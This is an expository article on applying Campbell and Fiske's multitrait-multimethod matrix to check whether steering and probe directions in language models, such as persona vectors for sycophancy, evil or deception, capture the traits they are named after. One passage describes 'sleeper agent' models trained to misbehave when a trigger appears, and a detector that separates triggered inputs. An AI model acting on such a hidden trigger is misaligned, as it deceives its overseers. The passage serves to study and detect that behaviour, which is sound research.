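# Multitrait-Multimethod Analysis of Concept Directions in Neural Networks

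## What a concept direction is and what its name claims

Multitrait-multimethod analysis is a procedure for checking whether a measurement captures the trait it is named after. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised it in 1959 for psychological tests, where a questionnaire titled "anxiety" might measure something else, such as a respondent's habit of agreeing with any statement. Researchers who study neural networks now face a similar problem. They extract vectors from a language model's internal activity, name them after traits such as sycophancy, deception or honesty, and use them to monitor the model or change what it writes. Campbell and Fiske's procedure is one way to check whether these vectors capture the traits they are named after.

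### Activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its first layer turns each token into a list of numbers. Further layers revise those lists one after another, and a final step converts the result into probabilities for the next token. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) represents the output of each layer as a table with one row per token. Each row is the activation vector for one token at that layer, and in current models it typically holds several thousand numbers.

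Most language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ denotes the activations after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ denotes the activations after that layer's attention term is added. The attention term moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term is computed from $h'_\ell$ at each position separately. Because each layer adds these terms to a running total, researchers call that total the residual stream. The activation space is the space of all vectors that can occur in the residual stream at a given layer, which is $\mathbb{R}^d$ for a model with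 $d$ numbers per token.

A single coordinate of this space is unlikely to represent a single concept. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and no operation in the residual stream singles out its axes, so a concept may lie along any direction. Under the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts do lie along a direction, and the concept is more strongly present the further an activation extends in that direction. Barez and colleagues list many counterexamples, including concepts that occupy curved surfaces, and regard the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

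A concept direction is a vector $v$ in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. It has two uses. To read the concept off, they project an activation onto the direction, which yields a single score:

$$s = \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

To push the model towards the concept, they add the direction to the activations while the model is generating text:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v.$$

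This is steering. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way.

Two directions $u$ and $v$ from the same layer can also be compared with each other. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The lengths of the vectors drop out.

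### Three ways of obtaining a direction

All the common methods start with two contrasting sets of texts, one that shows the trait and one that does not. They differ in what they compute from the model's activations on those texts.

Difference in means is the simplest. It takes the average activation on the examples with the trait, $\mu_+$, and subtracts the average on the examples without it, $\mu_-$:

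$$v_{\text{DM}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) calls it the de facto standard for steering vectors.

A linear probe is a classifier. It predicts the probability that a text shows the trait from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates,

$$p(\text{trait} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

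and training picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that fit the labelled examples best. The weight vector $w$ then serves as the direction.

The two recipes can give different directions from the same data. Difference in means ignores how widely the examples scatter around their class averages, whereas a probe gives less weight to coordinates with more scatter, because they are less useful for telling the classes apart. If both classes follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$. For example, suppose an activation space has two coordinates that are uncorrelated within each class. The class averages differ by 1 in each coordinate, and the variance within a class is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. Difference in means gives $(1, 1)$ and the ideal probe gives $(1, \tfrac14)$, so their cosine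 similarity is about 0.86 (an angle of 31 degrees). Real probes can differ more from difference in means. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that when there are fewer examples than dimensions and the classes separate cleanly, a logistic probe trained with a vanishing penalty on its weights approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which depends on the few examples nearest the boundary.

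The remaining recipe needs matched pairs, each made of two texts that ideally differ only in the trait. It computes the difference $\delta_i$ between the activations of each pair and takes the first principal component of those differences, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes. In one common form this is the unit vector along which the differences are largest overall:

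$$v_{\text{PC}} = \underset{\lVert v \rVert = 1}{\arg\max} \sum_i (v \cdot \delta_i)^2.$$

If all the pairs differ in nearly the same way, the component is close to the difference in means. Otherwise, it follows whatever varies most across the pairs, which may not be the trait. Its sign is arbitrary, so someone has to check the labels to decide which end is "more sycophantic".

### The persona-vector pipeline

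The best-known method for finding directions for character traits is the persona-vector pipeline of Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises. Chen and colleagues ran it on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their main traits were evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). A user supplies only a trait's name and a description in ordinary language. The pipeline does the rest automatically, in steps that Kocielnik and colleagues lay out.

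A large language model first reads the description and writes five pairs of contrasting system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. For sycophancy, one prompt in a pair might tell the model to flatter and agree with the user, and the other might tell it to give its candid opinion. The same large language model also writes a scoring rubric and forty questions likely to bring out the trait, half for extraction and half for later evaluation. The model under study then answers each of the twenty extraction questions ten times under each prompt, which gives 1,000 responses for each side of the contrast. Another language model scores every response for the trait, and the pipeline discards responses that don't match their prompt, such as a candid answer when the prompt called for flattery.

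What is left goes back through the model. The pipeline averages the activations over the tokens of each response, leaving out the prompt and the question, then averages over responses, and subtracts:

$$v_{\text{syc}} = \frac{1}{|R_+|}\sum_{r \in R_+} \bar h(r) \; - \; \frac{1}{|R_-|}\sum_{r \in R_-} \bar h(r),$$

where $R_+$ and $R_-$ are the surviving sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses and $\bar h(r)$ is the average activation over response $r$. So a persona vector is a difference in means, with a particular way of producing the examples. There is one such vector per layer.

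Anthropic tested the vectors for both steering and projection. Steering with the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent information. Projection showed that activity along a vector rose before the model began a response with the corresponding trait, so this activity could be used to predict whether the response would show the trait.

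Others have since run the recipe with small changes and on a much larger scale, and producing names for directions now takes very little effort. *Neural Transparency* (2025) applied it to a three-billion-parameter Llama model with 400 responses, keeping responses to the trait-eliciting prompts that scored above 50 out of 100 and responses to the opposite prompts that scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) required a score of at least 50 for both the trait and coherence, and steered at one layer about halfway through the model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) starts from a list of 240, including "acerbic" and "speculative".

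### What the name adds

The subtraction at the end of the pipeline returns a vector whatever trait description went in at the start. A researcher who calls the result "the sycophancy direction" is therefore adding something to the arithmetic, and what the name adds is two claims. One is that the vector captures sycophancy however sycophancy is elicited, whether by a system prompt, by a user who fishes for compliments on a bad poem, or by training on flattering text. The other is that it does not capture something else equally well: evil, say, or a general readiness to misbehave. (Psychologists call the evidence for these claims convergent and discriminant validity.)

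A vector could fail on both counts if the prompts behind it differ in more than the concept. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, where steering along an "age" direction also changes gender if its prompts contrast young women with old men. Text contrasts have the same weakness and are harder to inspect. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that the two sets of prompts often differ in length, syntax, answer format and framing as well as in the concept, and all of these differences go into the average.

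Suppose, then, that the sycophantic responses differ from the others in three respects and that each contributes its own vector. Let $s$ be sycophancy proper, $b$ behaviour that the developers trained the model to avoid, and $f$ whatever the trait-eliciting prompts have in common as prompts, such as an order to exaggerate. Difference in means then returns

$$v = s + b + f.$$

If $s$ is very small, the direction is roughly a vector for "disapproved behaviour in this prompt format", but it would still pass the two tests that researchers usually run.

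A probe can be accurate by relying on features that merely accompany the property in its label, as Barez and colleagues stress. The held-out questions use the same system prompts and the same judge, so the new responses differ in $b$ and $f$ just as the old ones did, and the vector sorts them almost perfectly. The standard safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and report how much better the real one does. This shows that the real probe has found a regularity in the activations and is not just flexible enough to fit anything, but it does not help here because $b$ and $f$ are real regularities.

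They also describe a result from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied "sleeper agent" models, trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from a generic contrast, the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes or with no, and it separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one.) They explained that the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions separate them. This is good for an alarm, but it makes the high score almost no evidence of what the direction means, because many other directions would also score high.

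Steering looks like a stronger test because it shows that the direction affects behaviour and does not merely accompany it, but it doesn't show that the effect is specific to the named trait. If $b + f$ is added to a model that a user has just asked for praise, the model flatters, because flattery is the disapproved behaviour in that situation. A judge with a rubric for sycophancy then records a rise in sycophancy. The score might also have risen if the same judge had used a rubric for evil or hallucination, with questions suited to that trait, but testing one trait at a time would not reveal this.

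A similar problem has occurred with vectors meant to improve reasoning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors built by contrasting a model's successes with its failures on pairs of sentences that contradict each other. In the models studied, success almost always meant answering "contradiction" and failure almost always meant answering "entailment". The expected difference is therefore a preference for one answer label over the other rather than reasoning. Using a principal component instead did not fix the problem, because it was computed from the same contrast, and the model's accuracy on entailment items fell to 44.2%.

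Kocielnik and colleagues studied risk-taking, which is closer to a character trait. They derived one family of directions from instructions for a gambling task in which the model chooses how many cards to turn over. The bold version told the model to "flip as many cards as possible", and the cautious version told it to flip very few. Steering with these directions made four open models take more risk. However, much of the "risk" direction encoded large numbers. When the researchers removed the components that the directions shared with surface cues, mainly words for large and small quantities, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained (95% interval 18 to 47%).

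They also built a risk vector with a simplified version of the persona pipeline. The vector raised the models' self-reported risk-taking profile, which a researcher could take as confirmation. But it also raised every other scale of the personality questionnaire, including conscientiousness, on which human risk-takers score low. The simplified pipeline used a fixed list of questions written for other traits and had no judge to filter the responses, so this result should not be taken as evidence against the original pipeline. It does show that a steering test can give a positive result for a vector that mostly makes a model agree with descriptions of itself. Comparing the vector with random directions, the usual control for steering and one that Kocielnik and colleagues ran, would not have exposed the problem, because random directions do not make a model more likely to agree with such descriptions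 either.

A concept vector's success in one prompt format is weak evidence that it will work in another. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), vectors for the concept "antonym" steered best when they were tested in the same format as the prompts they came from. Vectors from French or multiple-choice prompts could carry the language or layout along with the concept.

Better contrasts and cleaner arithmetic reduce the contamination. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), for instance, removes variation in incidental topic and style before computing the direction. It reports better steering than comparable methods on four benchmarks and three models, as well as a check with deliberately planted confounds. But better steering towards sycophancy is still a test of a single vector against a single trait, and $b + f$ does well on such tests. Exposing it requires comparison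 with other vectors. Sycophancy vectors from a different kind of prompt or a different algorithm would share $s$ but not $f$, while vectors for evil and hallucination from the same pipeline would share $b$ and $f$ but not $s$. Campbell and Fiske's matrix arranges these comparisons in one table to show whether directions for the same trait, obtained by different methods, agree more closely than directions for different traits obtained by the same method.

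## The multitrait-multimethod matrix of Campbell and Fiske

When psychologists rejected a test in the 1950s, it was usually because it correlated too weakly with other measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, stressed that a test can also be rejected for correlating too strongly with measures of other traits. Their matrix shows both faults in one table. Each correlation is calculated across people who took every test. It is close to 1 if the same people score high on both tests, and close to 0 if scores on one don't help predict scores on the other.

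### The premises

A measurement needs confirmation by an independent procedure. If an anxiety questionnaire agrees with a near copy of itself, this is weak evidence that it measures anxiety, because the copy has the same flaws. Agreement with observers who never saw the answers is much stronger evidence. Campbell and Fiske compare this to a historian becoming confident about a past event when many independent sources agree on it. Convergent validity is evidence that different methods of measuring the same trait agree.

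A psychologist who proposes a new trait also needs evidence that it differs from the traits already in use. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure of one trait does not just duplicate measures of others. Social intelligence is the classic example of a trait whose measures lacked discriminant validity. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike correlated the subtests of a social intelligence test with those of an ordinary mental alertness test, both of which covered memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The three social subtests correlated only .30, .23 and .31 with each other. The social vocabulary subtest, which was about recognising mental states, correlated .47 with the ordinary vocabulary subtest, more than with either of the other social subtests.

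Campbell and Fiske describe every test as a trait-method unit, which combines content specific to one trait with a procedure that could be used for many traits. The items on an anxiety questionnaire are about worry, but a habit of agreeing with any statement also raises the score, as it would on other questionnaires in the same format. Method variance is the part of the variation in scores that comes from the procedure.

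Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on what the tester wants to measure. A psychologist who studies the tendency to agree would treat it as a trait rather than a nuisance. Campbell and Fiske show this by swapping the roles in Thorndike's data. They treat memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and social and abstract content as two methods of measuring them. The correlations don't change, but the .47 between the two vocabulary subtests now counts as agreement on a trait. With the roles swapped, vocabulary and comprehension show some validity, whereas social intelligence showed none under the original roles.

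Researchers need at least two traits and two methods to separate the effects of trait and method. If they use only one method, a high correlation between tests of two traits could mean that the traits are related or that the tests share a procedure, and the researchers can't tell which from the data.

### The matrix and its four kinds of entry

The matrix contains the correlation between every pair of trait-method units. Campbell and Fiske illustrate it with invented numbers for three traits (A, B and C), each measured by three methods (1, 2 and 3). A1, for example, is trait A measured by method 1. Parentheses mark reliabilities, and bold type marks correlations between measures of the same trait by different methods.

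| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | (.89) | .51 | .38 | **.57** | .22 | .11 | **.56** | .23 | .11 |
| **B1** | | (.89) | .37 | .22 | **.57** | .11 | .22 | **.58** | .11 |
| **C1** | | | (.76) | .09 | .10 | **.46** | .11 | .12 | **.45** |
| **A2** | | | | (.93) | .68 | .59 | **.67** | .43 | .34 |
| **B2** | | | | | (.94) | .58 | .42 | **.66** | .32 |
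| **C2** | | | | | | (.84) | .33 | .34 | **.58** |
| **A3** | | | | | | | (.94) | .67 | .58 |
| **B3** | | | | | | | | (.92) | .60 |
| **C3** | | | | | | | | | (.85) |

The entries fall into four kinds, according to what the two measures share:

| Kind of entry | Term in the 1959 paper | Example | Range in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (same trait, same method) | Reliability diagonal | A1 with itself: .89 | .76 to .94 |
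| Same-trait, different-method agreement | Validity diagonal | A1 with A2: .57 | .45 to .67 |
| Different-trait, same-method agreement | Heterotrait-monomethod triangle | A1 with B1: .51 | .37 to .68 |
| Different-trait, different-method agreement | Heterotrait-heteromethod triangle | A1 with B2: .22 | .09 to .43 |

The diagonal of a multitrait-multimethod matrix contains an estimate of each test's reliability. In an ordinary correlation matrix, the diagonal contains only 1s, because any set of scores correlates perfectly with itself. Trochim explains in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that researchers can estimate reliability by giving the test twice or by checking how well its items agree with each other.

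### The four criteria

The first criterion, convergent validity, requires correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait to be significantly above zero and large enough to justify further study. The nine such correlations in the example range from .45 to .67, so all of them meet this criterion.

The other three criteria concern discriminant validity. The second is that two measures of the same trait should correlate more with each other than either does with measures that share neither its trait nor its method. A1 and A2 correlate .57, well above the correlations of A1 with B2 (.22) and C2 (.11) and of A2 with B1 (.22) and C1 (.09). The other eight pairs also pass easily. Campbell and Fiske admit that this requirement may look too obvious to state, but they found that published tests often failed it, sometimes even when measures of the same trait correlated substantially.

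The third criterion is harder to satisfy. A measure should correlate more with an independent measure of the same trait than with measures of other traits that use the same method. A1 passes narrowly, correlating .57 with A2 and .56 with A3, compared with .51 with B1 and .38 with C1. B1 and C1 also pass, but every measure that uses method 2 or 3 fails. For example, A2 correlates .57 with A1 and .67 with A3, but .68 with B2, which measures a different trait by the same method. Campbell and Fiske thought that failing this criterion was probably typical of research on individual differences.

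A single entry can count in favour of one measure and against another. C1 and C2 correlate at .46, which is higher than C1's correlations with A1 and B1 (.38 and .37) but lower than C2's correlations with A2 and B2 (.59 and .58). Trochim treats C as locus of control, method 1 as a paper-and-pencil test and method 2 as teachers' ratings. The comparison then suggests a problem with the teachers' ratings in particular.

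The fourth criterion is that the traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever methods measure them. In the example, A and B are always the most closely related pair. Within method 1 they correlate .51, while the other two pairs correlate .38 and .37. Between methods 1 and 2 the correlations for all three pairs are much lower, but the correlation between A and B is still the highest at .22, compared with about .10 for the others.

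The matrix also indicates how much method variance there is. A1 correlates .51 with B1 but only .22 with B2. The two traits are the same in both cases, so if the tests are about equally reliable, the extra .29 comes from the shared method. Kenny (2012), in *Multitrait Multimethod Matrix*, points out that the two figures would be equal without method variance. Some later accounts reduce the criteria to a single ranking. Cuzzocrea and Sawilowsky (2009), in *Robustness to Non-Independence and Power of the I Test for Trend*, for example, expect reliabilities to be highest, followed by same-trait agreement, then different-trait, same-method agreement, and finally different-trait, different-method agreement. The first two steps of that ranking support validity. But a gap between the two kinds of different-trait agreement is a sign of method variance, so it should not count in a test's favour.

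Applying the criteria takes judgment. Campbell and Fiske set no thresholds and thought summary statistics inappropriate at that stage, because they wanted psychologists to use the matrix to improve their tests rather than to pass final verdicts on them. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, list the objections of early critics. One was that the criteria don't separate method variance from random error. If A2 is unreliable, its correlation with A1 falls, which makes the method variance in A1 look larger than it is. Another was that the criteria tacitly assume that methods are unrelated to each other and to the traits, and that each method affects all traits equally. Kenny describes later work in which Campbell and O'Connell found that a shared method raises correlations more between traits that are already related, rather than raising all correlations by the same amount. Statisticians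 have since built models to address such problems, but Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that experts still disagree about which model to use, and that some researchers go back to the original criteria.

### Courtesy and honesty in schoolchildren

One of the earliest real matrices comes from a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey. Schoolchildren judged each other's character and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Campbell and Fiske reproduce the results for courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, the four traits with the best validity out of the eight.

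The peer ratings of different traits correlated between .63 and .78, close to the ratings' reliabilities of .74 to .89. A child whom classmates considered courteous was nearly always considered honest and hard-working too, which may reflect a general good or bad impression (a halo effect). Yet the peer ratings and the word-association test hardly agreed about any trait, with same-trait correlations of .13 for courtesy, .12 for honesty, .10 for poise and .16 for school drive. The honesty score on the association test correlated more with peer ratings of poise (.16) than with peer ratings of honesty. Only the same-trait correlation for school drive exceeded all the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.

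The association test was also unreliable, with reliabilities of .28 to .42, and this lowers every correlation that involves it. Psychologists can make a rough correction by dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}.$$

For courtesy, this gives $.13/\sqrt{.82 \times .28} \approx .27$. Across the four traits, corrected same-trait agreement ranges from .18 to .28, while the corrected correlations between peer ratings of different traits range from .80 to .92. Random error therefore explains little of the failure.

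A result like this doesn't show which of the two methods is at fault. Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities: neither method measures the trait adequately, one of them measures something else, or there is no single trait and people's responses depend on the particular test. They thought the last possibility could lead psychologists to revise the concept instead of abandoning the test.

### Assertiveness and poise in clinical psychologists

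Campbell and Fiske found better data in an assessment of first-year students of clinical psychology. Their analysis covers 124 men and 22 traits. Each student rated himself and three teammates he had lived with for six days, and his teammate score was the median of the three ratings he received from them. Three staff members also agreed on a rating for each student, but they had already seen the other ratings, so the cleanest comparison is between the teammate scores and the self-ratings.

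The paper includes a smaller matrix of five traits. Two of them, Assertive and Unshakable Poise, had very different results. For each pair of raters, the table below gives the same-trait agreement and the highest correlation that either measure had with a different trait rated by the other source.

| Raters compared | Assertive: same trait | Assertive: highest different trait | Unshakable Poise: same trait | Unshakable Poise: highest different trait |
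|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and teammates | .71 | .41 | .20 | .38 |
| Staff and self | .48 | .37 | .22 | .27 |
| Teammates and self | .46 | .36 | .14 | .15 |

Assertive passes every comparison, including the harder one with other traits rated by the same source, where its highest correlation is .37. Unshakable Poise fails in all three rows. The staff's ratings of poise correlated more strongly with the teammates' ratings of cheerfulness (.38) than with the teammates' ratings of poise (.20). Unreliable ratings can't explain this, because the poise ratings had a reliability of .84 for the staff and .74 for the teammates.

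The good result for Assertive depends partly on which traits are in the table. The full set of 22 traits includes Talkative, and students' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated slightly more with teammates' ratings of their talkativeness (.48) than with teammates' ratings of their assertiveness (.46). Campbell and Fiske draw the general lesson from such cases that two clearly distinct methods are enough to demonstrate convergence, but nobody can show that a trait differs from all other traits. A matrix can only show that a measure of A overlaps little with particular measures of B and C. In their example, social poise would probably be easy to distinguish from aesthetic interests, but a researcher should also distinguish it from leadership.

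The full data met the fourth criterion better. The 22 traits form 231 pairs, and each pair has one correlation in the teammates' ratings and another in the self-ratings. Across the pairs, these two sets of correlations correlated .84. So the two sources largely agreed on which traits go together, though they agreed much less about which students had each trait.

### Reliability, validity and relative validity

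Campbell and Fiske define both reliability and validity as agreement between measures of the same trait. For reliability, the methods are as similar as possible, and for validity, they are as different as possible. The difference is one of degree, and most pairs of measures fall somewhere in between. For example, the correlation between two halves of a test is slightly closer to validity than the correlation between scores on the same test taken twice in quick succession, because the two halves contain different items. A correlation between two measures of a trait is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar the methods are.

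Data from a 1952 study by Carroll, which Campbell and Fiske also reprint, illustrate the problem. They cover five personality traits, each measured by a questionnaire (the inventory), by self-ratings and by ratings from peers. The inventory and the self-ratings both rely on what people report about themselves. The averages are as follows:

| Methods compared | Same trait | Different traits | Difference |
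|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and self-ratings | .52 | .27 | .25 |
| Inventory and peer ratings | .33 | .14 | .19 |
| Self-ratings and peer ratings | .39 | .16 | .23 |

The inventory and the self-ratings agree with each other on the same trait much more than either agrees with the peer ratings. Their correlations for different traits are also higher, as one would expect if the two methods overlap, and subtracting this baseline removes most of their apparent advantage in validity. Similarly, in the invented matrix, methods 2 and 3 have both the highest same-trait agreement of any pair of methods and the highest baseline.

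Campbell and Fiske conclude that relative validity may be all that researchers can hope for in practice, meaning evidence of something specific to a trait beyond what the methods share. Researchers could take same-trait agreement at face value only if the traits were unrelated to each other and the methods were unrelated to each other, which would make the baseline zero. But a baseline of zero doesn't guarantee that the traits and methods are unrelated, because a negative relationship between the traits could cancel out a positive relationship between the methods.

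### Why fragments of a matrix mislead

Complete matrices were rare in 1959. Campbell and Fiske found that most published evidence was either a correlation between two measures of a single trait or a set of correlations between different traits measured by a single method. They thought both kinds of evidence made psychological tests look better than they were.

A study by Mayo shows how evidence that covers only one trait can mislead. Peer ratings of effort correlated .40 with an objective measure of effort, but peer ratings of intelligence correlated .46 with that same measure. Without the intelligence ratings, a reader would conclude from the .40 that the peers were good judges of effort.

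Evidence from a single method can mislead. Burwen and Campbell measured 57 people's attitudes to their father, their boss and their peers, using both an interview and a checklist of descriptive traits. In the interview, attitudes to father and boss correlated .64, and attitudes to boss and peers correlated .76. Across the two methods, attitude to the father in the interview correlated only .19 with attitude to the boss on the checklist, and attitude to the boss in the interview correlated only .08 with attitude to the father on the checklist. The .64 correlation alone seems to support the idea of a general attitude towards authority, but the low correlations across methods count against it, as does the higher correlation between boss and peers, who are not authority figures.

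Using several methods can also mislead researchers if they don't measure every trait with every method. Suppose a theory predicts that A is related to B but not to C. If a researcher measures A and B by questionnaire and C by observing behaviour, the results could fit the theory merely because A and B share a method.

Nearly four decades later, in *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)*, Fiske (1997) doubted whether published matrices had improved. He still recommended measuring each central trait by at least two methods, even when a full matrix was impossible. He wrote that correlations between two traits measured by just one method "seem useless". Correlations among the persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination would be of this kind, because a single pipeline produced all three.

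## What counts as a trait and as a method inside a network

To build a multitrait-multimethod matrix for a network, researchers first have to classify everything used to produce each direction as part of the trait or part of the method. The method is whatever they could reuse to extract a direction for a different trait. In the persona-vector pipeline, the method has four facets that researchers can vary separately: the extraction algorithm (difference in means), the prompt source (a language model working from a written description), the layer, and the token positions over which the pipeline averages. A sycophancy vector from this pipeline is a trait-method unit because it combines sycophancy with one choice for each facet.

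Campbell and Fiske advised psychologists to choose methods that they had no prior reason to think shared method variance. If the traits made this impossible, psychologists should at least vary the situations, the data sources and the people who observe or score. The four facets differ greatly in how much of this independence they provide.

### How independent the facets are

Changing the algorithm adds little independence if the prompts stay the same. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) has a typical setup. It uses 50 contrasting prompt pairs for each of five traits, computes a difference in means, and then extracts a second vector from the same pairs with principal component analysis. To see how much such vectors can share, let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the activations of pair $i$. The first principal component of these differences,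 computed without centring them, satisfies

$$\lambda v_{\text{PC}} = \sum_i (v_{\text{PC}} \cdot \delta_i)\,\delta_i,$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number. So the component is a weighted sum of the same differences that difference in means averages with equal weights. If every trait-eliciting prompt is also longer than its partner, the effect of length is in every $\delta_i$ and can end up in both vectors. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend much on the arithmetic, which is close to what reliability shows.

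Algorithms can also disagree because of how they preprocess the data. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) centres the differences between positive and negative examples before computing their principal component. If every difference runs from the negative example to the positive one, centring subtracts the difference in means, and the principal component reflects only the remaining variation. A low cosine similarity between the principal component and the difference in means would then be weak evidence about the trait.

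Layers are not independent either, because each one adds to a running total. For the same texts, the difference in means at one layer is the difference in means at the layer before plus the difference in the average updates:

$$v_{\ell+1} = v_\ell + u_{\ell+1}.$$

Suppose every update is 30% as long as the starting vector and perpendicular to it and to all the other updates. Adjacent layers then have a cosine similarity of about 0.96, and layers ten apart have a similarity of about 0.73, even though no layer has added anything related to the original direction. Agreement between neighbouring layers is therefore weak evidence for a trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) avoids choosing a layer by joining the vectors from nearly all of them into one vector and computing a single cosine. But the layers with the longest vectors then dominate the result, and it can't show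 whether the agreement is spread over many layers or comes from a few.

Token positions can differ more. At the last token of the prompt, a language model has processed the instructions and the question but not yet written the response. An average over the response also reflects the words the model chose. We can compare the two to check whether a direction for being about to flatter resembles a direction for flattering. However, attention carries information from the system prompt to every later position, so an instruction to exaggerate can affect both.

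Most of the independence between methods has to come from using different prompt sources, because changing the algorithm, layer or token position only changes how researchers process the same texts. Small changes in wording are not enough. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the same task or rubric, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode. That suits estimating the effect of wording alone, but variants matched this closely are nearly the same method, so their agreement is again close to a measure of reliability.

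Prompts written by two people working separately are a better pair of methods. Role-play, in which the model acts out a trait on instruction, and natural text that it only reads, such as old letters or reviews, are a better pair still, because they differ in author, format and purpose. The trait has to stay the same across both sources. If one source consists of compliments and the other of agreement with false claims, the resulting directions may differ only because these are two traits.

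### Hidden sharing

Two prompt sources that look different can have the same author. Suppose researchers want to compare role-play with letters, but one language model writes both and one judge decides which texts show the trait. If the writing model exaggerates everything, directions for different traits will resemble each other even across the two sources. This raises the baseline of the matrix, so the researchers can see that something is wrong.

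Comparisons between different traits can't reveal a writing model's habit if the habit is specific to one trait. For example, the model might always portray sycophancy with exclamation marks and praise for "brilliant" questions. Both sycophancy directions would then contain this stereotype, while the deception directions would not. Agreement would be high within the same trait and low between different traits, which is the pattern that should indicate validity. Detecting the stereotype would require a different author and a different judge.

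Psychologists have had this problem with human judges. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from a 1954 study by Borgatta, in which observers rated people's popularity in a group discussion and again in a role-playing exercise. The two ratings correlated .66, but the same observers made both, so changing the situation did not make the methods independent. Neither rating correlated more than .25 with a measure of popularity based on the participants' own choices of friends. Popularity rated in one situation also correlated .58 and .66 with a different trait, expansiveness (a reputation for liking many people), rated in the other.

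Language models used as judges have a similar effect on benchmark scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, it tested whether a shared concept or a shared score format better predicted similar rankings. With three formats distinguished, format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When the only distinction was whether a language model scored the benchmark, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. These results are for scores of outputs, but a judge could also affect directions, because its judgments determine which responses go into the averages.

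### Why the facets have to be crossed

Suppose one deception direction comes from difference in means on role-play at layer 16, and another from a linear probe on natural text at layer 24. If their cosine similarity is 0.2, the low similarity could come from the algorithm, the prompts, the layer or some combination, and no analysis of the two directions can show which. Researchers avoid this problem by crossing the facets, which means extracting a direction for every combination of trait, algorithm, prompt source and layer. They can then compare directions that differ in only one facet.

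With 5 traits, 3 algorithms, 3 prompt sources and 4 layers, there are $3 \times 3 \times 4 = 36$ methods and $5 \times 36 = 180$ directions, as long as token position stays fixed. A second position would double the number of directions to 360. The 180 directions form 16,110 pairs:

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same trait, different method | 3,150 |
| Different trait, same method | 360 |
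| Different trait, different method | 12,600 |

Among the 3,150 same-trait pairs, 180 differ only in algorithm, 180 only in prompt source and 270 only in layer. These pairs isolate the effect of each facet. Another 1,080 differ in all three facets, which makes them the most demanding test of convergence. A crossed design can also reveal combined effects, such as when two algorithms agree on role-play but not on natural text.

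The researchers need only 15 sets of texts, one for each combination of trait and prompt source, plus a second sample of each set to estimate reliability. Adding layers and algorithms takes little extra work, because one pass through the model gives the activations at every layer and the algorithms need little compute. But for any one trait, all the evidence about the effect of changing the texts still comes from three pairs of prompt sources, however many layers and algorithms the researchers add.

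Crossing is also useful within a single prompt source. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) combines every contrasting prompt with every question for each of 20 concepts, and splits the variation in the resulting difference vectors into parts due to prompts and to questions. The questions were the main obstacle to a consistent direction, which an average over all the combinations would have hidden.

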